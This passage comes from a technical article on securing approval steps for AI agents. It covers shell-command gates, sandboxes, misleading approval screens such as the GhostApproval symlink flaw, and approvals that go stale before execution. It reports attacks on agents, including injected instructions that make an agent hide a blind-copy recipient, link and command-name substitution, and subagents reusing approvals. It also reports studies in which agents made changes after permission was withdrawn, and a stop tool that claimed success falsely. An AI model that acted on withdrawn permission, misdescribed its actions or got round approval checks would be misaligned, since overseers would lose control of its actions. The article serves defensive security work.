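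Cornelißen describes the same error in Anthropic's Python library for building agents. A developer could continue an earlier session by giving the library that session's identifier. The library passed the identifier unchecked to the Claude Code program, which treated any identifier that began with a hyphen as a command-line option. An attacker could use this to run commands outside the library's permission system, but only in applications that accepted session identifiers from outsiders. Anthropic fixed the error in version 0.2.121.

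A stricter approach replaces the general shell tool with a narrow typed tool, such as `search_text(text, folder)`. The developer's code checks the two values and builds the argument array, so the model can't choose the program or its options. Trail of Bits considers this much safer than a list of "safe" commands, though one of its three attacks succeeded against such a tool that lacked the `--` marker.

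If an agent has a separate tool for each task instead of a shell, the developer has to write and maintain every tool, and the agent can no longer combine programs in ways nobody planned. That flexibility is much of the reason for giving a coding agent a shell, but a support agent with a dozen fixed tasks loses little without it.

ShellPlan tries to keep the flexibility by letting the model write ordinary shell commands, but it accepts only a strict subset of Bash. It parses the text once into a plan, checks every program, argument and redirection in the plan, and performs the expansions itself. Then it checks the expanded arguments and starts each program directly from the plan. As in the remedy for the wholesaler's refunds, the call is resolved once, and the gate and the executor both receive the result.

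ShellPlan therefore has to reproduce Bash's behaviour, and it doesn't always succeed. For one harmless test command, it printed an empty value where Bash would have printed "hello world". An error like this can mislead the agent or spoil its work, but it isn't a gate-executor mismatch, because the plan that ran was the one the gate had checked.

### Refusing what the gate can't parse

Any parser for a subset of the shell will meet commands outside that subset, and the gate should fail closed on them. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) examines three allowlist bypasses that the project patched in February 2026. The developers had treated them as separate bugs, but the analysis traces all three to the assumption that a program can determine what a command will do by parsing its text. In one case, the gate and the shell interpreted a line break inside quotation marks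 differently, and the gate missed a nested command. As part of the fix, the gate now fails closed on such line breaks by treating its analysis as failed whenever it finds one.

When a check refuses a command, the user has to answer a prompt, or the work may go unfinished if nobody is there. Li tested ten models with no person available. With ShellPlan, they completed 74 of 100 harmless tasks, compared with 93 without a gate, and none of the 90 attack runs succeeded, compared with 62. The drop from 93 to 74 overstates the effect on ordinary work, because 40 of the harmless tasks deliberately asked for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support. On the other 60, the six most capable models completed all 36 of their tasks with or without the gate. The four smaller models dropped from 17 of 24 to 13 because they were worse at finding another way to do the task.

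The number of read-only steps a checker refuses also depends on how the agent writes its commands. Li replayed recorded sessions from two collections of coding tasks. ShellPlan accepted 343 of 456 read-only steps in the first collection but none of 108 in the second, because that agent began every command by changing directory, which ShellPlan can't handle. A person supervising that agent would have faced a prompt at every step. The fix may be simple, since 198 of the 221 refusals of read-only steps were caused by either the change of directory or a line-numbering program that wasn't on ShellPlan's list.

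A refusal also has to be final unless a person overrides it. Alibaba's Qwen Code detected nested commands and decided to ask the user, but a user's standing rule allowing the outer command changed "ask" to "allow".

Refusing unparseable commands doesn't help if the parser makes a mistake without reporting a failure. The tree-sitter-bash error produces a valid parse with one command missing, so there is no parse failure to trigger a refusal.

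### Limiting the damage with a sandbox

Trail of Bits recommends a sandbox as the main defence, ahead of any check on the command. The operating system checks each attempt to open a file or a network connection when it happens, so a sandbox doesn't need to parse the command, and quoting, abbreviated options and nested commands don't affect it. A sandbox also restricts programs whose arguments don't show what they will do. For example, a command that runs a project's tests runs whatever code the tests contain.

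Approval and confinement should be separate settings, so that a misread command still runs inside the sandbox. Li's measurements of Codex support this. In Codex's read-only sandbox, none of the 55 commands with risky arguments made a lasting change to a file. But when a user's rule allowed a command such as `uniq` to run without a prompt, Codex 0.171.0 also ran it outside the sandbox, even if the user had chosen read-only mode. By Li's count, 39 of the 55 commands would then have taken effect. Live sessions with two models confirmed this for all five commands that Li tried.

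Researchers have also tended to study the two defences separately. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never test sandboxes and permission systems against each other on the same benchmark. The permission systems in those papers also assume that whoever writes the policy makes no mistakes. Li later tested both defences together in Codex, and the flaw was in the connection between them.

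A sandbox protects only what its settings put out of reach. When Li let Codex write to the project folder, the sandbox blocked changes to Git's internal files but permitted all 20 test changes to ordinary project files, as it should under that setting. If the gate misreads a command that deletes project files, the files are still lost. A read-only sandbox prevents changes but may still let a command read private files, which Li's tests didn't cover. In the salaries example, the misread command only reads a file in a folder the agent is allowed to use, so a sandbox that leaves the folder readable wouldn't stop it.

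## Does the person see the call that will run?

The program that draws the approval screen has to interpret the call's arguments, just as the gate predicate and the executor do, and it can get them wrong or leave some out. When the staff member in the refund example approved the 40 euros, her approval was only as reliable as the code that wrote the line on her screen. A better predicate wouldn't have helped her, because a gate can stop exactly the right calls and still show the person the wrong information about them.

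### Where the text comes from

The simplest way to fill an approval screen is to let the agent describe what it is about to do. The description is usually easy to read, but nothing guarantees that it matches the call. Kodathala and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to email a report to their boss. An attacker who controls the agent makes it blind-copy the email to the attacker's address. The approval request correctly lists the boss, the file and the subject line, but omits the second recipient.

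Text from an outside tool server has the same weakness. MCP's elicitation feature lets such a server ask the user a question. In the researchers' test, MCP's Python library passed on the server's message unchanged, including 400 blank characters and text that imitated trusted labels. Payments of 10 to one account and 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both ran after the answer "accept". The MCP specification already directs sensitive requests to a different mode, which keeps them away from the program that displays these forms.

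Some approval screens show only some of the call's fields. The sample card for AP2, Google's protocol for payments by agents, shows a name that the merchant chose but not the merchant's identifier, which the payment depends on. Two different payees can therefore look the same on the card.

The safest source for the approval text is trusted code, which runs where the agent can't change it and builds the text from the call. When Kodathala and colleagues displayed the blind-copy email this way, the card's title listed both addresses and a warning line gave the number of recipients. The agent's description appeared at the bottom, in a box marked as untrusted. Most developers have to build such a card themselves. Of the ten agent runtimes the researchers audited, only OpenClaw came with a card that makes invisible characters visible and limits the length of what it shows.

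Even trusted code can produce a misleading approval screen if it copies an argument without working out what the argument refers to. In 2026, security researchers showed that several coding assistants had this problem with file names.

### GhostApproval

A symbolic link can point to a file as well as a folder. When a program writes to a link that points to a file, the operating system normally writes to the target file. Links have ordinary uses, such as letting two projects share one settings file. Git can store links, so a developer who downloads a project gets them too.

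Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published in July 2026, describes how links misled users of six coding assistants. Wiz is a cloud security company. According to SecurityWeek, it belongs to Google, which makes one of the six assistants.

Wiz built a test project containing a link that looked like an ordinary settings file but pointed to a sensitive file outside the project, such as the one that lists who may log in to the developer's machine. The project's instructions included adding a line to the settings file. If a developer told the assistant to set up the project, the assistant would write that line to the sensitive file, which could let the attacker log in.

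Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity asked the developer first, but showed only the link's name, not the file it led to. The tool call contained the same name, so comparing the screen with the call would have found no difference. In Wiz's test of Claude Code, the agent had already identified the target as a shell configuration file in its reasoning, yet the prompt read only "Make this edit to project_settings.json?"

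Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf changed the file before the developer could decide. Amazon Q then offered an "Undo" button, and Windsurf showed buttons to accept or reject the change. Undoing the change restores the file but can't reverse a login that has already happened. Augment didn't ask for approval at all. It also read files through links, and in one test it showed the contents of a dummy credentials file in the chat.

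| Product | What the developer saw | When the file changed | Response and latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An "Undo" button | Before the developer could decide | Fixed in May 2026 |
| Windsurf | Buttons to accept or reject | Before the buttons appeared | Acknowledged in June 2026; no fix by July 8 |
| Augment | No prompt | Without approval | Acknowledged in February 2026; no fix by July 8 |
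| Claude Code | The link's name | After approval | Report rejected; current versions resolve links and warn |
| Cursor | The link's path, with the proposed change | After approval, in Wiz's test | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | The link's path | After approval | Fixed in May 2026 |

Amazon's fix is in version 1.69.0 of the language server that its editor plugins share, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026). Releasebot's *Augment Code Release Notes* (2026) mentions tighter workspace and file safeguards in a September version of Augment, but the description is too vague to show that Augment fixed this flaw. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports no evidence that attackers had used the technique when Wiz published its findings.

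The official record for Cursor describes a different failure from the one Wiz saw. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-50549 Detail*, Cursor resolved a path before writing, to confirm that it stayed inside the project. But if it couldn't resolve the path, it used the original one and wrote without approval. MITRE's *CVE-2026-50549* (2026) explains that an attacker could force this, for example with a link to a file that didn't exist yet. In this account the check failed open and the user saw no approval screen, so a more accurate screen would not have helped. The two accounts may come from different discoveries, since The Hacker News reports that Cursor's advisory credits both Wiz and another team, Cato AI Labs.

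A third team, Adversa AI, had already found the same pattern and published it in May 2026 as SymJack. It affected six coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The agents all used ordinary file operations, which follow links automatically, but asked the user to approve the path as written.

Wiz recommends that a tool resolve links before it shows a prompt, warn clearly if the real target is outside the project, and write nothing until the person has approved. Cursor's case adds that the tool should refuse to write if it can't resolve the path. (A link can also change after the person has approved the edit, so the tool can't rely on the target it showed earlier.)

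### Does a misled user's approval count?

Anthropic rejected Wiz's report as "outside our current threat model". It argued that the user had consented twice, by confirming that they trusted the folder and then by approving the edit. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, Anthropic's position is that a user who does both is responsible for the decision.

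Wiz replied that informed consent requires accurate information. A developer who sees the name of a settings file can't make a meaningful decision about a login file. Wiz leaves open whether a tool should protect its users from deceptive projects.

Anthropic has a point, because developers often run code from projects they trust, and malicious code can do this kind of damage without a link. But a person's approval is weak evidence of consent if the prompt left out the most important fact. Trusting a folder also doesn't obviously include permission to change files outside it.

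The same AWS bulletin covers a second flaw, in which a project's configuration files could run commands automatically. AWS fixed the flaw even though it only worked if the user had trusted the project when asked.

The disagreement matters less in practice now that Claude Code warns its users. Anthropic told Wiz that it had added the warning as part of its own security work in version 2.1.32, nine days before it received the report. But Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as affected, and its report doesn't resolve the discrepancy.

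### How much difference the display makes

Kodathala and colleagues tested whether a card generated from the call leads to better decisions than the agent's own description. Every approver was a simple program or a language model, so the study had no human subjects.

One experiment used AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which attackers try to divert agents from everyday tasks such as email and banking. The researchers created 609 pairs, each combining a user task with an attack. In each pair, the agent claimed to be doing the user's task but requested the attacker's action. The approver was a program that compared the screen with the user's task and refused if they differed.

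When the screen showed the agent's description, 54% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 3% when it showed the trusted card. The attacks that succeeded with the card all used actions that the gate's rules allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page. The program never overlooked anything on the card, so the 3% is a best case. The 609 pairs reuse only 26 attacks, so the margins of error are wide, at 42% to 65% for the description and 0% to 11% for the card.

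A second program treated the agent's explanation as true whenever the screen included it. With this approver, 54% of attacks succeeded whether the screen showed the trusted card or the description. The rate fell to 5% only when the researchers removed the explanation from the card. A third program was the imperfect approver from the researchers' flooding test. Even when the agent described its actions honestly, this program let through 20% of attacks when the screen showed only the payee and amount, and 6% when it showed the full card.

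Moving the card from the agent's own machine to the user's phone did not measurably change these results. But none of the simulated attacks tampered with the machine's display, which is the main attack a separate phone would prevent.

The researchers tested 15 reviewer models from nine companies. The models judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that looked somewhat suspicious, such as a large payment that the user had asked for. They caught 30% of the attacks when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the trusted card. All 15 approved the blind-copy email when they read the description and refused it when they read the card.

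Some of this gap follows from the design, because some descriptions of attacks were identical to descriptions of harmless requests, so no reviewer could have told them apart. With only the description, the models never caught hidden recipients, but they caught 96% of web addresses with look-alike characters because the description repeated the address. The low score therefore mostly reflects missing information rather than poor judgement. Models that had the card also seemed to ignore the agent's explanation, since removing the explanation changed at most two of the 34 decisions for any model.

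The trusted card also led the models to refuse 16% of the harmless requests, compared with none when they read the description. Most of these refusals resulted from how the researchers built the test. To avoid using real content, they filled the messages with dummy text such as "<report placeholder>", which appeared on the card but not in the description. The models cited this text in 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those, the rate would have been about 2%. Still, reviewers who see more have more reasons to object, and real messages also contain odd-looking details.

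### What to put on the card

A good card shows the resolved call, including any defaults and what each name refers to. For the wholesaler's order B3, a card that listed only the two fields the model wrote would leave out the currency. A card for the resolved call might look like this:

```text
REFUND 9,500.00 GBP (11,875.00 USD)

To        the card that paid for order B3
Order     "B3"        from the agent's call
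Amount    9,500.00    from the agent's call
Currency  GBP         added by the shop: currency of the original payment

Agent's explanation (unverified)
"Refunding 9,500 dollars for the damaged parts."
```

The explanation states the wrong currency, but the reviewer can see the error because the card's title shows the correct one. If the card showed only the explanation, she would approve a refund worth 2,375 dollars more than she thought.

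For a file, the card should show the resolved path, with a warning if it leads outside the project. For a command, it should show the folder the command will run in and the exact list of arguments. Some effects, such as everything a long script will do, won't fit on a card, but the card can at least show that the command runs other code. Kodathala and colleagues' card does this when a command passes code directly to an interpreter such as Python.

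Their card also has several defences against arguments designed to deceive the reader. It puts quotation marks around text, so that the word "true" doesn't look like the logical value `true`. It replaces a long run of blank characters with a count, because an attacker can use blanks to push the harmful part of a command off the screen. Argument names that the agent chose appear in their own section, so that a name like "Verified" can't be mistaken for a label from the gateway. The title exposes the blind copy because it lists every recipient, account, web address and file path, whatever the argument is called.

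All of this makes the card longer and more tiring to read. Leaving things out would shorten it, but an attacker could then hide the harmful part in whatever is missing. The researchers compromise by keeping everything on the card but making some parts less visible. The targets and warnings come first, long values are cut off with a button to show the rest, and the agent's explanation stays closed until the reader opens it. Cutting off a value also triggers a warning that there is more to see.

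Some values shouldn't appear in full. OpenClaw's card hides passwords and similar secrets, which protects them from anyone who can see the screen but also prevents the approver from checking which secret the command will use. A designer could show a name for the secret, such as "test database password", as long as trusted code supplies the name.

### Harm that appears only in sequence

A card can show every detail of a call and still not show why the call is harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into `report.csv`. Later, the agent asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed and the file name is correct,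 but the request is harmful because of what went into the file several steps earlier.

A running total can catch a large payment split into small ones, but here there is nothing to add up. The researchers propose what they call consequence-oriented approval. The screen shows the user's original instruction, the exact pending call, and a short description of what the call would do given the earlier steps. In this case, the description says that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that the call would send that file to the auditor. The reviewer can open the records of the steps that support the description. The screen doesn't label the request as a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the instruction.

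To test this, the researchers gave each of 80 volunteers one of four approval screens. Each volunteer decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of them harmful. The last two screens in the table contained the same facts, organised differently.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
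| With the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| With the user's instruction and a log of all steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

The volunteers approved fewer harmful requests when they saw more information, but each decision took more than twice as long with the full log as with the short description, and they found the full log much more demanding. They also refused slightly more of the harmless requests.

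The benefit of reorganising the facts is less certain. After adjusting for differences between the scenarios and participants, the researchers estimated that the consequence screen reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so there may have been no benefit. When the harm depended on several steps, which a single statement may be too short to explain, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each screen.

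The test was also easier than ordinary work in one respect, since half of the requests were harmful and the volunteers had good reason to stay alert.

The statement on the screen comes from a separate program, the monitor, which records each tool call and tracks where every file's contents came from. It ignores the agent's own account. When the agent creates a file from several inputs, the monitor assumes that the new file may contain material from all of them:

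sources(new file) ⊇ sources(input 1) ∪ … ∪ sources(input k)

The symbol ⊇ means that the set on the left includes every element of the set on the right. This rule keeps the monitor from losing track of sensitive data, but it can't distinguish a file of totals from a file of full invoice rows, because both come from the same rows. The monitor also has to check how the agent produced the file.

In a separate test without human reviewers, the monitor correctly flagged 107 of 120 harmful requests, missed seven, and marked the other six as having too little evidence to judge. When the researchers let it block both the requests it flagged and those it couldn't judge, the number of harmful actions that took effect fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with one agent, and from 58 to 7 with another. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. When some tool activity was missing from its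 records, the monitor caught about 64% of the requests whose harm depended on earlier steps, compared with 86% when the records were complete.

In deployment, a harmful request that the monitor misses could reach the reviewer with a reassuring summary attached. The volunteers never faced this problem, because every summary they read was correct. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could make people trust the request more than they should, and they propose a study in which some summaries are deliberately wrong.

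## What can change between approval and execution?

Even if an approval screen describes a call accurately, the approval can be out of date by the time the call runs. Anything the check depended on can change during the check-to-use gap, which is the time between a check and the action that relies on it. Security researchers call the resulting failures TOCTOU ("time of check to time of use") and studied them in file systems long before AI agents existed. The gap may last a fraction of a second in a file system, but it can last a weekend when an agent is waiting for a person to approve a call.

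### One withdrawn deployment

Suppose an agent is about to deploy build 218 of a web shop to production. Santos-Grueiro's main example of a stale approval is a similar deployment. The times and build number here are invented.

| Time | Event | Approval in force? | Files changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The owner approves the deployment of build 218 | Yes | No |
| 9:05 | The agent reads the approval and prepares its request | Yes | No |
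| 9:20 | The owner hears of a fault on the payment page and withdraws the approval | No | No |
| 9:30 | The deployment service confirms that the build, target and settings match the request | No | No |
| 9:31 | The service puts build 218 into production | No | No |

The service reported success, although the owner had withdrawn permission eleven minutes earlier. The service checked the files one minute before it acted, so it would probably have caught a changed file. But nobody checked the approval after 9:05, so a withdrawal during the next 26 minutes had no effect.

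Checking the approval again at 9:30 would have caught this withdrawal, but not one that came thirty seconds later. Santos-Grueiro tested this with an approval service and a separate ticket service. A second check just before the write stopped every change whose approval was already gone, but when the approval disappeared after that check, the change went through in every run. To close the gap completely, the service has to check the approval in the same indivisible step as the write.

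Santos-Grueiro also ran the deployment scenario with coding agents built on OpenHands, an open-source toolkit. The agents fixed old bugs in a Python library, tested the fixes and published them. In one condition, the owner withdrew the production approval after the agent had read it, and the release service checked only the state of the code. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 published to production in all 12 runs. Every fix passed its tests, so a report on the quality of the code would have shown nothing wrong. (Two weaker models rarely got as far as publishing.)

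### Six things that can change

| What changes | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The stored call | The amount of a waiting refund changes in the database | The approval |
| The approval | The owner withdraws it, or it expires | The call and the files |
| The resource | A colleague edits the ticket that the agent is about to close | The call and the approval |
| The program behind a name | An installation puts a different program called `cat` first in the search order | The command text |
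| A file the action relies on | A colleague edits a script that the approved command runs | The command text |
| The session or agent using the approval | A subagent runs a command that a person allowed the main agent to run | The command and the rule |

Whether a pending call survives depends on the software that stores it. *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports tests in which a developer rebuilt an agent while a call was pending. The call survived and the person's answer applied to it when the rebuilt agent used the same store and conversation thread, but the call was lost when the store was empty. An approval sent on the wrong thread had no effect on either thread's pending call. The last two outcomes are inconvenient but safe, because neither lets a call run without approval.

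The same tests also found unsafe ones in agents that review calls in batches before passing them to the step that runs tools. Of six workflows that skipped the normal route to that step, three ran a call before anyone had been asked, and one ran a call after the person had rejected it. Anyone who can write to the store can also substitute a different call on purpose, so the software should compare a resumed call with the one the person approved.

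An approval can lapse without being withdrawn. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) tested expiry, changes to the policy or to the approval's scope, and an unavailable approval service, among other conditions. In 112 scripted operations with outdated permission, a gate that relied on the original approval blocked none, while one that checked again before each sensitive operation blocked all 112. The second gate also let legitimate work continue in all 32 recovery cases. The problem also affects software other than agents. Santos-Grueiro cites a 2024 flaw in Jenkins, a program that automates software builds, that let people rerun a script after an administrator had revoked its approval.

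*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that how much withdrawing permission can prevent depends on how far the action has progressed. Withdrawal doesn't retrieve information that a recipient already has. If a purchase request times out, the purchase may or may not have gone through. If the agent tries again, it may buy a second item under an approval that covered only one.

Stopping the agent's task may not end the process behind it. In tests of command-line agents, *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found that Claude Code's stop tool reported success and removed the task from its list while the process kept running. Codex stopped the right process, and Google's Gemini CLI had no stop tool.

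The resource can change without anyone editing the approval or the call. *Approved Too Late* (2026) describes "verdict staleness" in systems that adjust themselves while they run, where a reviewer model's approval was right when given but the system has since changed. An agent's own actions can also change the resource. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, each of the five models requested two edits to a ticket in one message, and both approvals were for version 7. The first edit created version 8, and the second still ran. Under the study's policy, the second edit was unauthorised, but a person who approved both together would presumably have expected the first to change the ticket.

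Permissions can also pass to agents that the person never considered. *Ring-0 by Default* found that subagents in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI could write outside the workspace if and only if the parent agent could, in all 45 runs. In OpenCode, by contrast, a subagent inherits only the parent's prohibitions, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026). Withdrawing a permission has to affect subagents too. *DelegateGuard* (2026) warns that a queued subagent may start after somebody has cancelled the task that created it, so its design treats a permission as revoked if any permission above it in the chain has been revoked.

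### How often do agents rely on old information?

An agent can create a check-to-use gap even without an approval step. For example, it might find a free hour in a calendar and then book a meeting, assuming the hour is still free. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for this pattern in 66 AgentDojo tasks that each needed at least two tool calls. They reviewed the tasks by hand and judged that 56 contained a read followed by an action that relied on it.

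They then tried three defences with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The first rewrote the user's request to discourage risky sequences, which reduced vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. The second used only the tools' descriptions to detect risky pairs, and caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. The third merged two tools into one, so the model didn't have to process the result of the first call before making the second. That cut the average gap from 1.7 seconds to 0.07 seconds in the part of the benchmark where they measured it.

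With all three defences together, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. If the percentages refer to all 66 tasks, the improvement is about three tasks. The percentages are also hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans, which would be 83% of the tasks. In this study, a run is vulnerable if a change could have caused harm, whether or not anything changed. Merging tools would not help much when a person has to make a decision after the first step and before the second.

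### What do agents do when permission changes?

In an experiment by Santos-Grueiro, an agent worked through 18 tasks on local services, with instructions to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered something the approval depended on. The agent got no signal, a factual notice, or only a tool for checking the current status. Each model faced two such interventions per task, which gives 36 runs in each of the three conditions.

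The table shows how many runs ended with the task complete but the change unauthorised. The services in these runs did not check the permission themselves. The Claude Fable 5 figures include only runs that the provider's safety filter didn't interrupt.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs where the agent used the status tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
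| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |

The numbers without a signal are high partly because of the test's design. In 22 of the 36 cases, the agent could not discover the change, so any run that finished the task counted as unauthorised. The other 14 cases are more informative because the agent could have discovered the change with its ordinary tools. GPT still completed 8 of those without authority, Sonnet 9 and Gemma 13.

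A notice worked well for the three strongest models. Qwen did worse partly because it often requested the write in the same message as the preparation, before a notice could arrive. The status tool most helped GPT, which nearly always used it. Sonnet used it in a third of its runs and improved less, while the other three models changed little. The tasks were synthetic, and each model ran each task once per condition, so the figures compare kinds of signal but don't estimate how often agents exceed their permissions in real use.

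Normal measures of success can miss this problem. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable approval to three tasks from τ-bench, a public test of customer-service agents, and withdrew it just before the agent's first change. Four of the five models made the unauthorised change in all three runs, and the benchmark gave those runs full credit because it checks only the final state of the database.

When an agent built with LangChain requests a call that needs approval, it pauses, waits for the answer, and then runs the call without giving the model another turn. Even a model that knows something has changed therefore has no chance to act on it. In 23 runs with five models, Santos-Grueiro changed something the approval depended on during that pause. LangChain carried out all 28 pending writes without valid authority. In matched runs with an added check at the ticket service, none went through.

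LangChain runs its approval rule again when the agent resumes, but the rule doesn't check whether the approval is still valid. LangChain also matches answers to pending calls by their position in a list, which works only if the list stays in the same order.

### Wang's six kinds of mismatch

The studies so far changed a fact and observed the result. Wang instead asked which part of an approval fails to limit what runs and sorted the failures into six classes. The table shows the rates measured in Claude Code, with 95% confidence intervals.

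| Class | What Claude Code allowed in the test | Runs | Rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | An approved test command read a file that the approval didn't name | 20 of 20 | 100% (84–100%) |
| Argument | An approved commit included an extra file because of a hook | 9 of 20 | 45% (26–66%) |
| Temporal | A saved rule took effect in a later session | 20 of 20 | 100% (84–100%) |
| Tool, different name | A shell command reached the network when only a web tool had permission | 0 of 19 | 0% (0–17%) |
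| Tool, same name | An approved command name started a different program | 20 of 20 | 100% (84–100%) |
| Delegation | A subagent used the main agent's approval | 18 of 19 | 95% (75–99%) |
| Semantic | The agent's description of a command didn't name the file it touched | 2 of 20 | 10% (3–30%) |

In the two tool tests, Claude Code's check detected when the agent switched to a tool it had no permission to use, but could not detect when a different program ran under a permitted command's name. The operating system looks up a command's name in an ordered list of folders and runs the first match. Wang allowed the agent to use `cat`, which displays files, and put another program named `cat`, which also wrote to a file, earlier in the list. In one run, the model considered using its read permission as a way to write and declined, reasoning that this would be wrong, but its seemingly harmless read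 had already caused the write.

These rates are weak evidence about ordinary projects, because Wang built each environment to expose a particular weakness. The substitute program and the test script, like the commit hook, were in place before the approval, so those failures can happen even if nothing changes afterwards. The set-up for the temporal test wrote the saved rule straight into the settings file, so the test didn't involve two real sessions.

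The intervals are also less certain than they look. Every run loaded the computer's existing plugins and a summary of the previous session, so one run could have influenced the next. In the semantic test, a program checked whether the description contained the file's name, and no person judged whether the description was misleading.

### The approved file and the files behind it

Wang's environments were artificial, but approved commands in ordinary projects can also depend on other files. A deployment often starts from a workflow file, which lists the commands an automation service will run. One command might be `terraform apply`, which creates the cloud servers and permissions described in the project's Terraform files. If somebody edits a Terraform file after a reviewer approves the workflow file, the workflow file stays the same, but the command can create different servers or permissions.

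Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, measured how often other files that a run reads could change while the approved file stays the same, using 20 public software projects. For each project, Hossen chose a file that a reviewer might approve, identified the other files that its run reads, and went through up to 500 past commits. Of 5,251 commits, 542 changed at least one of the files the run reads. The approved file stayed the same in 296 of those 542 (54.6%), so a check that looked only at that file would have missed all 296.

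One project accounts for 130 of the 296 commits, and without it the share falls to 43.6%. The approved file missed only 1 of 24 relevant commits in projects where a program generates the workflow files, but 145 of 184 where the workflow relies on separate deployment settings. Hossen chose the projects because their approved files depend on others, so the results don't apply to all software projects. The commits were also ordinary development work, and most were probably harmless.

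Two demonstrations on local copies show how much such an edit can change. In one, Hossen added a few lines to a Terraform file. Deploying it would have given a role write access to cloud storage that it could previously only read. In the other, the approved file contained the rules for accepting risky changes, but a separate settings file set how many people had to approve them. Changing one line in the settings file reduced that number from one to zero. A check on the approved file accepted both edits.

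### Should an approval cover everything that follows?

A better check alone can't settle whether someone who approves a command has also approved whatever it triggers.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Approval Laundering*, take the strict view. They require the approval record to cover every effect that the approved command could produce from the state the project was in when the person decided:

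Eff(τ) ⊆ Rep(p) for every possible run τ

Eff(τ) is the set of effects in a run τ, sorted into six broad kinds such as writing files or using the network. Rep(p) is the set of effects stated in the approval record p. Under the formula, every effect in the run must appear in the record, though the record may also list effects that never happen. Wang's formula is similar but compares effects with what the approval's wording permits.

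An automatic rule that uses only the approval record can't enforce a policy that depends on details missing from that record. Suppose two package installations have identical records, but one also runs a script that an attacker has added. The policy should allow the harmless installation and block the other, but the rule has to treat them the same. Randomizing the decision doesn't help, because the rule would still allow both with the same probability, while the policy requires a probability of 1 for the harmless installation and 0 for the other.

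Zhang and colleagues compared 111 approval records with the runs that followed. Read literally, 40 of the records omitted at least one effect. The number fell to 17 when the researchers added general knowledge of what such commands do, and to 13 with the project's own configuration files. The drop from 40 to 17 also supports a more permissive view, in which approving a command covers the effects a developer would expect from it. In one example, the record of a package installation covers starting a program but not writing files, though any developer knows that installing a package writes files.

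The permissive view is that someone who approves a command accepts what it normally does in that project. She can read the project's hooks and scripts, and a prompt that listed every effect would be too long to read carefully. Anthropic took a similar position when it rejected the GhostApproval report. But someone who has just joined a project may not know what its commands normally do.

The strict view also has practical drawbacks. A standing approval that covered all the files in Hossen's projects would need renewal after about one commit in ten. An approval covering only policy rules would need it after 20 of 1,034 commits, while one covering workflow steps stored in the same project would need it after 131 of 277, or nearly half.

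Someone also has to decide which files or effects to include. When Hossen reviewed 30 draft lists of files, 12 needed changes and another 10 were unusable for the study. Codex and Claude Code covered every relevant file in 59 of 62 attempts at the same job. But two of Claude Code's records for a Terraform deployment contained none of the 42 Terraform files, and nothing about those records looked wrong. Zhang and colleagues predicted effects before the command ran and were exactly right for 13 of 17 workflows, compared with 9 when they used only the command.

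The two views differ most about effects that were already built into the project when the person approved, and less about later changes. If somebody edits a Terraform file after the review, the person had no chance to see the new version, so even a permissive reading of a one-off approval shouldn't cover the edit.

Standing rules are a harder case because they approve a command in advance for repeated use. A developer who allows an agent to run the project's tests expects it to edit the code and rerun them many times. Asking her after each edit would defeat the purpose of the rule, so she has to accept that the approved command will run code she hasn't seen. That may be reasonable for tests in a sandbox, but it is much harder to justify for a deployment that can grant access to production data.

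## How can an approval be tied to exactly what runs?

Many of the failures described so far happen because the approval refers to a name, a piece of text or a whole run, and the executor acts on something that fits this reference but isn't what the person approved. The usual way to tie an approval to one exact action is to record the action once, in full, and have the screen, the approval and the executor all use that record.

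### The rule for payments

Banks faced this problem before AI agents existed. A customer who enters a one-time code proves that she has the right phone, but the code alone doesn't show what she agreed to pay, so a fraudster who gets it can use it for a different payment. A 2018 European rule, known as dynamic linking, prevents this by making each code valid for only one amount and one payee.

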